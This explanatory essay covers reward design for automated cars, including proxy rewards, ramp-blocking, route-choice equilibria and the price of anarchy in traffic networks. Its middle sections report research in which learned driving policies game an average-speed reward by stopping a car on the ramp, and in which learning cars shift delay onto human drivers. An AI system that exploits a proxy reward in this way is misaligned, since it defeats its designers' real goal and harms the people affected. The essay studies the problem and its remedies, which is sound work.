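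To absorb a wave, a car has to let the gap ahead grow when its leader speeds up and shrink when its leader brakes. On a motorway, other drivers move into the gap. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that large gaps may trigger lane changes and make the strategy less effective. Their ring had only one lane and drivers were told not to pass, so the researchers could not test this.

The *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) from AAA, the American motoring association, suggests that the problem is real. Testers drove five 2024 models in heavy Los Angeles traffic to evaluate their driver assistance, not their string stability. Before the main drives, they found that wider gap settings led too many drivers to cut in, so they used the closest setting on every car that allowed it. For almost all the cars that Gunter and colleagues modeled, disturbances also grow fastest at this setting. A driver who follows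 closely to avoid cut-ins can therefore make traffic worse for the cars behind.

Cut-ins delay the smoothing car less than they seem to. Each one moves it back by one place, or roughly two seconds, so ten extra cut-ins on a commute add about twenty seconds. For the road as a whole, most of this time is not lost, because the driver who cuts in gains it. Braking is a more serious problem, because a car that slows to reopen its gap after every cut-in is less comfortable to ride in and can start the kind of wave it should be absorbing.

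A car can sometimes smooth traffic without leaving a large gap. If it drives at the average speed of traffic, it covers the same distance in the same time with less braking, and on the ring the first program left no large gap once the wave had gone. But the wave has to be damped first, and on an open road the drivers behind receive most of the benefit. Kalabić, Grover and Aeron (2020), in *Optimization-based incentivization and control scheme for autonomous traffic*, therefore expect passengers to want some incentive before letting their car take part. A toll would instead charge a car for the harm it causes.

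The designer can also make the reward account for the cars behind. The car can estimate its amplification factor from its own speed and its leader's, without observing anyone behind it. The reward could then penalize the car whenever its speed swings are larger than its leader's, meaning that it passes on a larger disturbance than it received. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to prediction by including disturbance amplification in the training objective of a model that forecasts how cars in a line will move. In a self-driving car, such a penalty would favor smoother following even when the passengers lose a few places in the lane, so the owner would still need a reason to leave this behavior switched on.

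## Rewarding the whole traffic stream and choosing what to measure

A designer can reward every automated car for how well traffic moves on the whole road, instead of adding a term for the cars behind. The average speed of all vehicles is an obvious measure, because it is easy to compute and faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. With this measure, a car that makes fifty others brake loses reward. But keeping one car from driving at all can increase the reward.

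### One car on the ramp

Suppose 20 cars are on a highway at 25 meters per second (90 km/h), and an automated car is waiting on the ramp. If it stays there, the average speed of the 21 cars is

(20 × 25 + 1 × 0) / 21 ≈ 23.8 m/s

If the car merges, the others slow down to make room, and all 21 cars drive at 22 m/s. The reward is higher when the car stays on the ramp, because its speed of zero lowers the average by only 1.2 m/s, while merging slows every car already on the highway by 3 m/s.

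Each additional waiting car adds another zero to the average, and with three cars on the ramp the preference reverses.

| Cars on the ramp | Average speed if they stay | Average speed if they merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 m/s | 22 m/s |
| 2 | 22.7 m/s | 22 m/s |
| 3 | 21.7 m/s | 22 m/s |

The reversal assumes that three merging cars slow the highway no more than one does. If they slowed it to 21 m/s, blocking the ramp would still score higher. It also assumes that the average includes the waiting cars. If the sensors cover only the highway, the average stays at 25 m/s however long the queue gets.

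If the reward is based on total travel time instead, whether holding the ramp car helps depends on how long it waits. Over one kilometer, a car needs 40 seconds at 25 m/s and about 45.5 seconds at 22 m/s, so holding the ramp car saves the 20 highway cars a total of about 109 seconds. If the ramp car can later merge into a gap without slowing anyone, holding it reduces total travel time for waits of up to about 115 seconds and increases it after that. Ramp meters, the traffic lights at some highway entrances, hold cars back for this reason. A short hold can be good policy, but the average speed at any moment doesn't distinguish it from a long one, because it is the same whether the car has waited ten seconds or an hour.

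### Larger policies that stop the merging car

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported this behavior in Flow, research software for training automated cars inside the traffic simulator SUMO. A learned policy set the acceleration of a few cars and received only the positions and speeds of those cars and the ones directly ahead and behind. The other cars followed a standard formula for human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front.

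The true reward in these experiments combined short commutes with gentle acceleration. Pan and colleagues trained policies with increasingly large neural networks on four *proxy rewards*, measurable stand-ins for the true one.

| Proxy reward | Type of error | Did the true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weighting | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weighting | Yes |
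| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontology | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes |

A weighting error measures the right outcomes but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontological error expresses the right goal in the wrong variable. A scope error measures over too small an area or too short a time, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Three choices set a reward's level: which variables to use, what area and time to cover, and whose outcomes to count. Ontological errors correspond to the first choice and scope errors to the second, but this scheme has no separate error type for the third.

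When average speed was the proxy, small policies let the automated car merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it also raised the average commute time, because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived. In tests on policies of a fixed size, finer control of the pedals also lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same.

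Pan and colleagues stress that the change was abrupt. Policies up to a certain size merged and larger ones did not, so tests on small policies would have given little warning. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, a tiny network with four hidden units. They measured how often a detector would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. For the average-speed proxy, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The test set contained only 23 policies, seven of them bad, so these figures are rough, but even the best detector does not appear dependable.

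Across traffic and three other simulated tasks, more capable policies earned a lower true reward under five of the nine proxy rewards.

### Fewer cars, higher speed

In the ring experiments, a driving policy could not raise average speed by keeping cars out, because the number of cars was fixed. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, call such road networks *closed* and distinguish them from *open* ones, which cars enter and leave. The number of cars passing per hour equals their density on the road times their average speed. Density is fixed on a ring, so a higher average speed means more cars pass per hour. On an open road, a policy can also raise average speed by lowering the density, and then fewer cars may get through.

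To test this, Cui and colleagues simulated a 700-meter highway with a 200-meter ramp. The simulator was set to send in 2,000 cars an hour on the highway and 200 on the ramp. One in ten highway cars was automated, and a single program controlled up to five of them at once. The table shows averages over 100 runs for traffic without automated cars and for policies trained on three rewards.

| Reward | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour | Average speed |
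|---|---|---|---|
| None (human driving model) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.3 m/s |
| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.3 m/s |
| Closeness to a target speed | 1,769 | 1,725 | 19.0 m/s |
| Number of cars leaving | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.2 m/s |

The average-speed policy made traffic more than two and a half times as fast as human driving, but 11% fewer cars got through. Dividing outflow by speed gives a rough density of 20 cars per kilometer for this policy and 31 for the one rewarded for cars leaving. An automated car can cause this by slowing down just after it enters, which leaves no room for the cars behind it to enter. Those cars are not yet in the simulation, so their waiting does not lower the average speed.

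The target-speed reward came with Flow and avoids much of the problem, apparently because of the way it averages. It squares each car's shortfall from the target speed, averages the squares and takes the root. In the ramp example, with a target of 25 m/s, one stopped car among 21 gives a shortfall of 25/√21 ≈ 5.5 m/s. Letting it merge slows every car by 3 m/s, which gives a shortfall of 3 m/s, so merging scores higher. Squaring gives very slow cars more weight, but this only raises the number of cars at which blocking scores higher. With 70 cars, one stopped car gives a shortfall of just under 3 m/s, so blocking would again score higher if a merge still slowed every car by 3 m/s.

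Cui and colleagues recommend *outflow*, the number of cars leaving per hour, because a policy that keeps cars out will eventually have fewer cars leaving. However, outflow does not distinguish highway cars from ramp cars. The highway alone could supply 2,000 cars an hour and the best policy got 1,804 through, so a policy could in principle match that score while holding every car on the ramp. The researchers mention another possible objective, minimizing the longest delay, which would keep any car from waiting forever.

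Outflow is also hard to learn from on a long road. The team built a simplified, single-lane version of Interstate 696 in Michigan, about 8 km long, and trained a policy to control up to 30 cars. When the policy was rewarded for outflow, 367 cars an hour got through, compared with 937 under the human driving model. Cui and colleagues attribute such failures to the number of possible joint actions, noise from distant cars and the delay before an action affects the reward. The trip takes eight minutes at 17 m/s. Each run lasted less than seventeen minutes, so a car that entered during the second half could hardly reach the exit before the run ended. Training the policy on the short merge and using it only around the highway's junction raised outflow to 1,017 cars an hour.

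Good control can even require a lower average speed. In *Self-Regulating Cars*, Bhardwaj, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) simulated a merge and slowed the incoming cars whenever the road ahead was about to become dense enough to jam. More cars got through and jams took longer to form, although average speed was lower by design. They then trained a program to set speed limits on a simulated highway network in Mainz, Germany. Its reward was the average speed on each stretch of 2 to 3 km, minus a large penalty if the stretch became too dense. Throughput rose by 5% and average delay fell by 13%.

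The density penalty discourages overfilling a road but not leaving it empty. Below the density limit, a stretch with ten fast cars earns the same reward as one with fifty. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that their reward leads to the highest sustainable throughput, but they assume that enough cars keep arriving whatever the program does. That assumption would not hold in the short merge that Cui and colleagues simulated, where the automated cars could reduce the number of arrivals.

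### Rewards that end at the exit

An outflow reward causes another problem when each car learns for itself. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) simulated a scaled-down version of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Traffic flowed freely with up to 2,300 cars arriving per hour. Above 2,500, a jam almost always formed, and only about 1,550 cars an hour got through. Some cars therefore have to wait before the bottleneck, and the researchers wanted the automated cars to be the ones that wait. Every automated car received the same reward, based on how many vehicles had just left the road.

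Even with a shared reward, what is best for one car may not be best for all, because a car stops collecting reward once it leaves the road. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that each choose whether to go or wait. The pairs below give car A's reward, then car B's.

| Car A | Car B | If rewards continue after the exit | If rewards stop at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
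| Goes | Waits | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Waits | Goes | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Waits | Waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both cars go, they cause a jam and receive 1 each. If only one goes, traffic flows and the reward is 2. When rewards continue after the exit, both cars benefit from this outcome. If both are waiting, either then has a reason to go, because going raises its own reward from 0 to 2.

When rewards stop at the exit, that reason disappears. If car B goes, car A gets 2 by waiting and 1 by going. If car B waits, car A gets 0 either way. Waiting is never worse, and it is better when the other car goes, so both cars can end up waiting indefinitely. Both have the same reward function, but the car that leaves has a shorter horizon.

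Rewarding cars after they leave would restore their incentive to leave, but it would also reward them for events they had little influence on, which makes learning harder. Vinitsky and colleagues instead sent each car that left back to the entrance during training, turning the open road into a loop. They turned this off for testing because a car might learn to manipulate traffic for its own next lap. With 3,500 cars arriving per hour, their best policies got 1,817 through when 5% of cars were automated and 2,034 when 40% were.

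Cui and colleagues had the same problem with a reward for average speed, in versions of their short merge where each car drove independently. A car that moves with the traffic receives the average speed as reward for as long as it is on the road, so its total reward equals the distance it travels. On a 700-meter road it earns 700 units whether it crosses at 20 m/s in 35 seconds or at 10 m/s in 70 seconds, and driving faster doesn't increase the total. If it stops while others keep moving, it still earns reward from their speed.

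The team combined this shared reward with a penalty for each time step a car spent on the road. They also tried a form of reward shaping, adding a bonus for leaving.

| Weight on own delay | Weight on average speed | Bonus for leaving | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 271 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 1,750 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 |

Without the bonus, cars rewarded only for everyone's speed brought traffic almost to a standstill, averaging 1.5 m/s. At some point an automated car stopped and let the merging cars pass at full speed. Cars that minimized only their own delay got 1,750 vehicles through, compared with 1,558 for the human driving model. The differences among the better rewards are less meaningful because results varied a good deal during training and the researchers kept the best of three policies for each reward.

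### Simulated drivers

Simulators are well suited to testing rewards because researchers can change the reward while keeping the road and the arriving traffic the same, and can measure every car's travel time, including that of the car on the ramp. These experiments are therefore good evidence that learning programs can learn to exploit the flaw in average speed. The flaw follows from how the average is calculated, so it would exist in any simulator or on a real road.

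They are much weaker evidence about what would happen on a real highway. In the simulator, a driver stuck behind a stopped automated car on a single-lane ramp can only wait. A real driver might honk, squeeze past on the shoulder or call the police, and an operator would probably notice within minutes. The size of the benefits is just as uncertain. In the short merge, traffic under the human driving model moved at only 7.3 m/s, which left a lot of room for improvement.

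Vinitsky and colleagues tested some of their simplifications, including a ban on lane changes at the bottleneck. When they allowed lane changes, outflow fell sharply if few cars were automated, because human drivers moved into the lane of any automated car that set off. The simulator may exaggerate this effect, since its cars change lanes instantly.

### Staying close to human driving

People choose average speed because it is a sensible measure of ordinary traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this observation to define *reward hacking* relative to a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

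The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, and a policy has hacked its reward only if it does worse than human driving. In the same simulated merge, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under human-like driving. Training on average speed led to blocked ramps, which human drivers almost never cause, and the correlation broke down in those conditions.

Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward on the merge. This is compatible with Laidlaw's result because Pan's group compared whole runs of policies that were already learning from the proxy, whereas Laidlaw's group compared single moments of human-like driving. A proxy's correlation with the true reward therefore depends on which driving a designer checks it on.

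Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. D, the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the base policy's:

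D = sum of (new share − base share)² / base share

The sum runs over every combination of situation and action, and each share is the fraction of time a policy spends in that combination, with later time discounted. Dividing by the base share makes the penalty larger for behavior that is rare under the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8, and a car stands still on the ramp in one step out of 10,000 under human-like driving but in one out of ten under the new policy. D is then about 100, and the term subtracted from the proxy gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 standard deviations. If the car stood there in one step out of 100 under human-like driving, the term would be only about 0.5 standard deviations.

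The remedy is to train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √D. A simpler and more common penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation, but small differences in action can add up. A car that brakes slightly harder than a human at every step soon stops, a situation the human would not have reached. The √D penalty accounts for the situations the car reaches as well as its actions in them.

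The table shows the true reward on the traffic task, as the median of five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None (human driving model) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Training on average speed alone made the outcome 25 times as bad as under human driving. With the new penalty, training on the same proxy achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. The simpler penalty did nearly as well in traffic, but the new one had a larger advantage in simulated insulin treatment and pandemic control, where penalties on actions brought no clear improvement over the base policy.

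These figures are favorable because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best strength they tried for each penalty, judged by the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. The theory suggests a penalty strength, but it depends on r, which the designer would have to estimate from at least some measurements of the true reward.

Penalizing departures from human driving also discourages some useful behavior. At the Bay Bridge bottleneck, automated cars increased throughput by waiting at the entrance, which human drivers seldom do voluntarily. The penalty would discourage this waiting as well as blocking ramps, because it measures only how unusual the behavior is.

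### When the designer asks for average speed

Designers could also avoid a bad proxy by describing what they want and having a program work out the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method called EARS that does this without running any drives. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of measurable features, such as speed or hard braking. The program then makes up pairs of drives, each described only by its feature totals, and asks which is better. It uses the answers to calculate a weight for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features.

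The researchers tested the method on the traffic task from 2022 with two target rewards. One combined closeness to a target speed with safe gaps and smooth driving, and the other was average speed alone. A language model compared the imagined drives using a written description of the target reward. The scores below show how well the resulting reward ranked 500 simulated drives. A score of 1 means the same order as under the target reward, and 0 means no relation.

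| Target reward | Description | Language model writes the reward directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Realistic | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Speed, gaps and smoothness | Very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed | Very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On one of the insulin targets, EARS raised the score from 0.27 to 0.85 with a realistic description, so the idea can work. In traffic, it reproduced the simple target, average speed, almost perfectly but largely failed on the target with several parts. However, average speed is the measure that favors blocking the ramp. A designer who asks for it gets a reward that ranks drives almost entirely by average speed, so the highway with one car stuck on the ramp still scores higher, at 23.8 against 22.

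Even when a reward scores high, we don't know what a car would learn from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no policies on the rewards they produced, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computing time. Their 500 drives came from policies at various stages of training on the target reward. A policy trained on the new reward could reach situations that none of those drives contain, as the larger policies did when they stopped the car on the ramp.

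## Route choice when every vehicle minimizes its own travel time

If every car in a city chooses the route that minimizes its own passengers' door-to-door travel time, total travel time can be longer than necessary, and in some networks every passenger arrives later than they needed to. This can happen even if every car predicts its travel time correctly and the reward matches what passengers want. Average speed failed as a reward for a different reason, which is that it is only a stand-in for what drivers want.

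### User equilibrium and system optimum

In a *user equilibrium*, no driver can arrive sooner by changing route if all other drivers keep their routes. J. G. Wardrop described this idea in a 1952 paper on road traffic. In the form that Mehr and Horowitz use, all routes in use between the same two places take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. Traffic tends toward this equilibrium because drivers leave slow routes for faster ones until the travel times are equal. The *system optimum* minimizes the total travel time of all drivers, which can require some drivers to take slower routes than others.

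The standard example of the difference is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about it in 1920. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of all cars using it, so it takes an hour if every car uses it and half an hour if half do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at the user equilibrium every car takes it and every trip lasts an hour. For any other split, the average trip in hours is

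x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and the other half 60. Nobody takes longer than at the equilibrium, but the arrangement isn't stable, because anyone on the wide road could save almost 30 minutes by switching.

With 1,000 cars, a driver who switches at this point delays each of the 500 cars on the narrow road by 3.6 seconds, for a total of 30 minutes, which is as much as the driver saves. Each further driver who switches saves less and delays the others more, but drivers keep switching because no car's reward includes the delay to other cars. In general, one more car on the narrow road adds 2x hours to total travel time, x for its own driver and x for everyone else. Drivers compare only x with the hour on the wide road, but reaching the system optimum requires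 comparing 2x with that hour. A toll equivalent to x hours of travel time would lead drivers to make the second comparison.

### A new road that slows everyone down

Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make a user equilibrium worse. In a simple example, 4,000 cars drive from a suburb to the center each morning. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. At the equilibrium, 2,000 cars use each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

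The city then opens a very short link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. At first, a driver who uses the link can take both narrow roads and arrive in 40 minutes, so drivers begin to switch. They keep switching because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, and a wide road takes 45. In the end, everyone drives on both narrow roads and every trip takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because a route with a wide road would take 85 minutes.

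The link can reduce total travel time, which is smallest when 500 cars take the link and 1,750 stay on each of the old routes. At this system optimum, the average trip takes about 64.7 minutes, 19 seconds less than without the link. The link makes every trip 15 minutes longer at the user equilibrium.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used models of the main streets of Boston, London and New York to look for streets whose closure would reduce delay. They chose one busy journey in each city, such as Harvard Square to Boston Common, and recalculated the equilibrium with each street closed in turn. Delay fell when they closed any one of six streets in Boston (out of 246), seven in London or twelve in New York. Most closures made traffic worse, and which streets are harmful can depend on the start and destination.

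### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum, using the worst equilibrium if there are several. The ratio is 60/45 = 4/3 in Pigou's example and 80/64.7 ≈ 1.24 in Braess's. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it cannot exceed 4/3 in a network of any size or layout if the travel time on every road rises linearly with traffic.

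A shorter proof than the original, which Mehr and Horowitz also build on, runs as follows. Let f be the number of cars on a road at the user equilibrium, x the number at the system optimum, and t(f) the road's travel time with f cars. Now freeze every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so at these frozen times no other routing has a smaller total. Summing over all roads,

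Σ f × t(f) ≤ Σ x × t(f)

The right-hand side is not yet the total at the system optimum, because it uses the frozen times instead of t(x). If t(f) = af + b, the difference on one road is

x × t(f) − x × t(x) = a × x × (f − x)

For a given f, this is largest when x is half of f, where it equals af²/4. That is at most a quarter of f × t(f), the road's total travel time at the equilibrium. Therefore

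equilibrium total ≤ optimal total + ¼ × equilibrium total

and the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimal one. Pigou's narrow road reaches this limit because it has exactly half as many cars at the optimum as at the equilibrium.

A few extra cars slow nobody down on an empty road but can slow traffic a great deal on a full one. A standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads models this by raising the ratio of traffic to capacity to a power, often the fourth. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives upper limits on the ratio of total travel time when every vehicle minimizes its own to the lowest possible total. These limits work out to about 1.63 for quadratic travel times and 1.90 for cubic ones.

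Pigou's example shows the reason if the narrow road takes x⁴ hours. At the equilibrium, everyone still needs an hour. At the optimum, a third of the cars use the wide road, the narrow road takes only 12 minutes, and the average is 28 minutes. The ratio is therefore 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power rises. However, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), networks that reach the worst case typically need finely tuned traffic loads and travel times.

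### Automated cars that take up less road

Human drivers already try to minimize their own travel time. An automated car rewarded for doing the same would choose the same routes as a well-informed human, so replacing such drivers with automated cars should not change the equilibrium. Automation could make the equilibrium worse only if something besides the driver also changed.

In the model by Mehr and Horowitz, automated cars increase road capacity by following more closely. A road can carry up to three times as many cars if all of them are automated and connected. Whether the extra capacity can increase total delay depends on how evenly it is spread across roads and on how many different journeys drivers make.

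| Journeys in the network | Capacity gain from automation | Can total delay rise? |
|---|---|---|
| One start and one destination | Same proportion on every road | No |
| One start and one destination | Different on different roads | Yes |
| Several starts or destinations | Same proportion on every road | Yes |

The second row shows Braess's paradox occurring without a new road. In one example, automated cars increase capacity only on the middle link of a network like Braess's. When 10% of the cars are automated, total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6 units, or about 3%. In another example, automated cars increase capacity on every road, but delay is still higher with a fully automated fleet than with no automated cars.

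The third row has a different cause, which a simplified version of their example shows. Three towns, A, B and C, form a triangle. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per 100 cars. The direct road from A to C takes 90 minutes plus one minute per 100 cars. Drivers from A to C can also go through B. All cars travelling only from A to B then become automated, and each takes up a quarter of the road space it did before.

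| Trip | Cars | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1,700 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 2,000 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 9,000 | 91 | 95.25 |

The road from A to B empties, so the number of drivers who go through B on their way to C rises from 100 to 525. The extra traffic adds about four minutes to the trip of 9,000 drivers from B to C, who gain nothing from the change, and total travel time rises by 1.4%. Mehr and Horowitz point out that this could happen if automated cars arrive first in a rich neighborhood.

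When capacity rises by the same proportion on every road and travel times are linear, total delay can grow to at most 4/3 of its value without automation. This bound comes from the same quarter as in the proof above. The examples prove that automation can increase total delay, but they are little evidence of how often it would, because the researchers chose the networks to show the effect.

### Cars that learn their routes by trial and error

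A user equilibrium also assumes that drivers have found their best routes, so cars that are still learning may be far from one. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 commuters who choose each day between a short route without right of way and a slightly longer one with it. The system optimum is for everyone to take the short route, which is also a user equilibrium and gives an average trip of 53.1 seconds. There is a second equilibrium in which everyone takes the long route and the average trip is 65.9 seconds.

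The researchers started from the better equilibrium and replaced some drivers with cars that learned by *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many programs learn at the same time. Each car's reward was the negative of its travel time. A single learning car soon found the short route. With ten learning cars, the outcome depended on the learning algorithm.

| Drivers | Average trip, all vehicles |
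|---|---|
| 22 humans | 53.1 seconds |
| 12 humans, 10 cars, the two algorithms that settled | 54.0 and 57.4 seconds |
| 12 humans, 10 cars, the other five algorithms | 67.0 to 71.8 seconds |
| The two algorithms that settled, with humans also changing routes | 70.1 and 72.3 seconds |

The five algorithms that failed left the cars choosing almost at random even after some 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. Problems appeared with as few as three to five learning cars. Learning is difficult because each car's best choice depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. When human drivers also responded to the disruption, traffic was slower than at the worse equilibrium, even with the algorithms that had settled.

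In this network the user equilibrium and the system optimum coincide, so Pigou's problem doesn't arise. The reward is right and the best outcome is stable, but the cars don't find it. In a follow-up on the same network, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), cars with this reward again took 62 to 66 seconds and the humans took 64 to 70.

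One objection is that nobody would let cars learn like this on public roads. Psarou and colleagues reply that training in a simulator requires an accurate model of how people choose routes, which does not exist yet. That is a fair warning about this kind of learning, but the result doesn't carry over to every automated car, because a navigation service that already measures travel times on both routes doesn't need thousands of mornings to learn them.

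A more recent simulation resembles a real city more closely. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) used the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles and four possible routes for each. Human drivers learned their routes for 300 days. Learning cars then replaced 40% of them and trained for 10,000 days.

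| Group | Change in travel time |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | +1.66% |
| Automated cars | −3.74% |
| All vehicles | −0.50% |

Human drivers in Ingolstadt lost the equivalent of 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip. Traffic as a whole became slightly faster, so the main effect was to shift delay from the automated cars to everyone else. The gain for all vehicles was barely larger than its variation between runs, 0.41 percentage points. Human drivers also lost time in the French town of Provins, at every share of automated cars the team tried.

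The simulated human drivers may be unrealistically easy to exploit, because they chose each route with a fixed probability and stopped learning when the automated cars arrived. Real drivers might never notice that they kept losing 20 seconds, but if some did and switched routes, the result could change in either direction.

### Competing route planners

Companies will probably coordinate their cars rather than program each one to act alone. A taxi operator, for example, can choose routes to minimize its whole fleet's total travel time. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) analyzes several such planners that share Pigou's two roads.

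Suppose four planners each control a quarter of the cars and split them evenly between the roads. The average trip takes 45 minutes. If one planner sends all its cars down the narrow road, a trip on that road takes 37.5 minutes. That planner's cars save 7.5 minutes on average, and the other planners' cars lose 3.75. The other planners have the same incentive to switch. The incentive weakens as a planner's share of the cars grows, because more of the cars it slows down are its own.

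If the planners choose only once and their cars obey, a formula in the paper gives each equilibrium. With N planners of equal size, a share N/(N + 1) of the cars takes the narrow road.

| Planners of equal size | Cars on the narrow road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 50.4 minutes |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 minutes |
| Every car for itself | 100% | 60 minutes |

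A single planner seems ideal here only if its passengers accept their assigned routes. Anyone on the wide road could take over the steering, switch to the narrow road and save half an hour. Taking turns doesn't solve this, because a passenger who takes the narrow road every day needs 30 minutes, while those who take turns average 45.

Geffner and colleagues show that several planners can keep cooperating when the same trips repeat every day. Each planner splits its cars evenly as long as the others do. If too many cars appear on the narrow road, the other planners route selfishly for several days. With four planners, the narrow road then takes 48 minutes, longer than the 45-minute average under cooperation, so a planner gains nothing by cheating. With two, it takes only 40 minutes, and a planner still gains by cheating. A lone planner could punish its passengers only by crowding the narrow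 road, which would hurt its own fleet.

Cooperation is therefore possible on Pigou's roads if every planner controls less than a quarter of the cars. The exact condition is that the narrow road takes more than 45 minutes when all planners route selfishly, and four equal planners also meet it. The result also depends on a long horizon, because every planner must care enough about future trips. The larger practical doubt is whether planners can see who is using which road, as cooperation requires. A real company might find it hard to tell a rival's cheating from an ordinary busy morning.

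### How large the loss is in real cities

The limits of 4/3 and 2.15 apply to the worst possible network. Actual cities could be much closer to the optimum, and researchers have tried to find out how close.

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used data from thousands of Singaporean students who carried sensors on their way to school. They divided the recorded travel times by the times Google's route planner gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's times for heavy traffic and 1.22 with its times for light traffic. These ratios are low mostly because they include students on buses and trains, whose ratio was about 1. For students in cars, the ratio was 1.40 to 1.94, above the limit for linear travel times.

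Neither comparison gives a true price of anarchy, because Google estimates how long one trip takes in given traffic, not how long it would take if a planner rerouted every car in Singapore. Comparing with light-traffic times overstates the loss, since some congestion would remain even at the optimum. Heavy-traffic times already include the delays that drivers' route choices cause, so using them can understate the loss.

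A later paper from the same project, *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), compared travel times with those for the same trips on empty roads and got a ratio of 1.34, which it treats as an upper limit on the price of anarchy. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites the earlier range of 1.11 to 1.22 as such a limit and concludes that Singapore's true value is definitely below 4/3. That conclusion is too confident, given the figures for cars and the later ratio of 1.34.

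The students' trips also fit an equilibrium only loosely. About 94% of those who kept to the same means of transport took the same route every day, as they would at an equilibrium. But travel times differed among students who lived near each other, attended the same school and traveled by the same means at the same time. Among students who were not the fastest in their group, the median student took 4 minutes and 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged 29 minutes. Habit seems to explain part of the delay attributed to selfish choice in the theory.

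Estimating the optimum requires a model of the whole network. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) built one for eastern Massachusetts from a year of speed measurements on 13,000 road segments. They looked for travel-time formulas under which the observed traffic would be a user equilibrium, then used the same formulas to calculate the best possible routing. The method compares the right two quantities, but it assumes that drivers are at an equilibrium, which the Singapore data put in some doubt.

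Youn and colleagues calculated a price of anarchy of at most 1.30 in Boston, 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. Their travel-time formula raises traffic to the tenth power, for which Pigou's example gives a worst case of about 3.5, so all three values are far below that limit. They are calculations for one journey per city on a simplified map, not measurements. Youn and colleagues still regard the extra travel time as serious.

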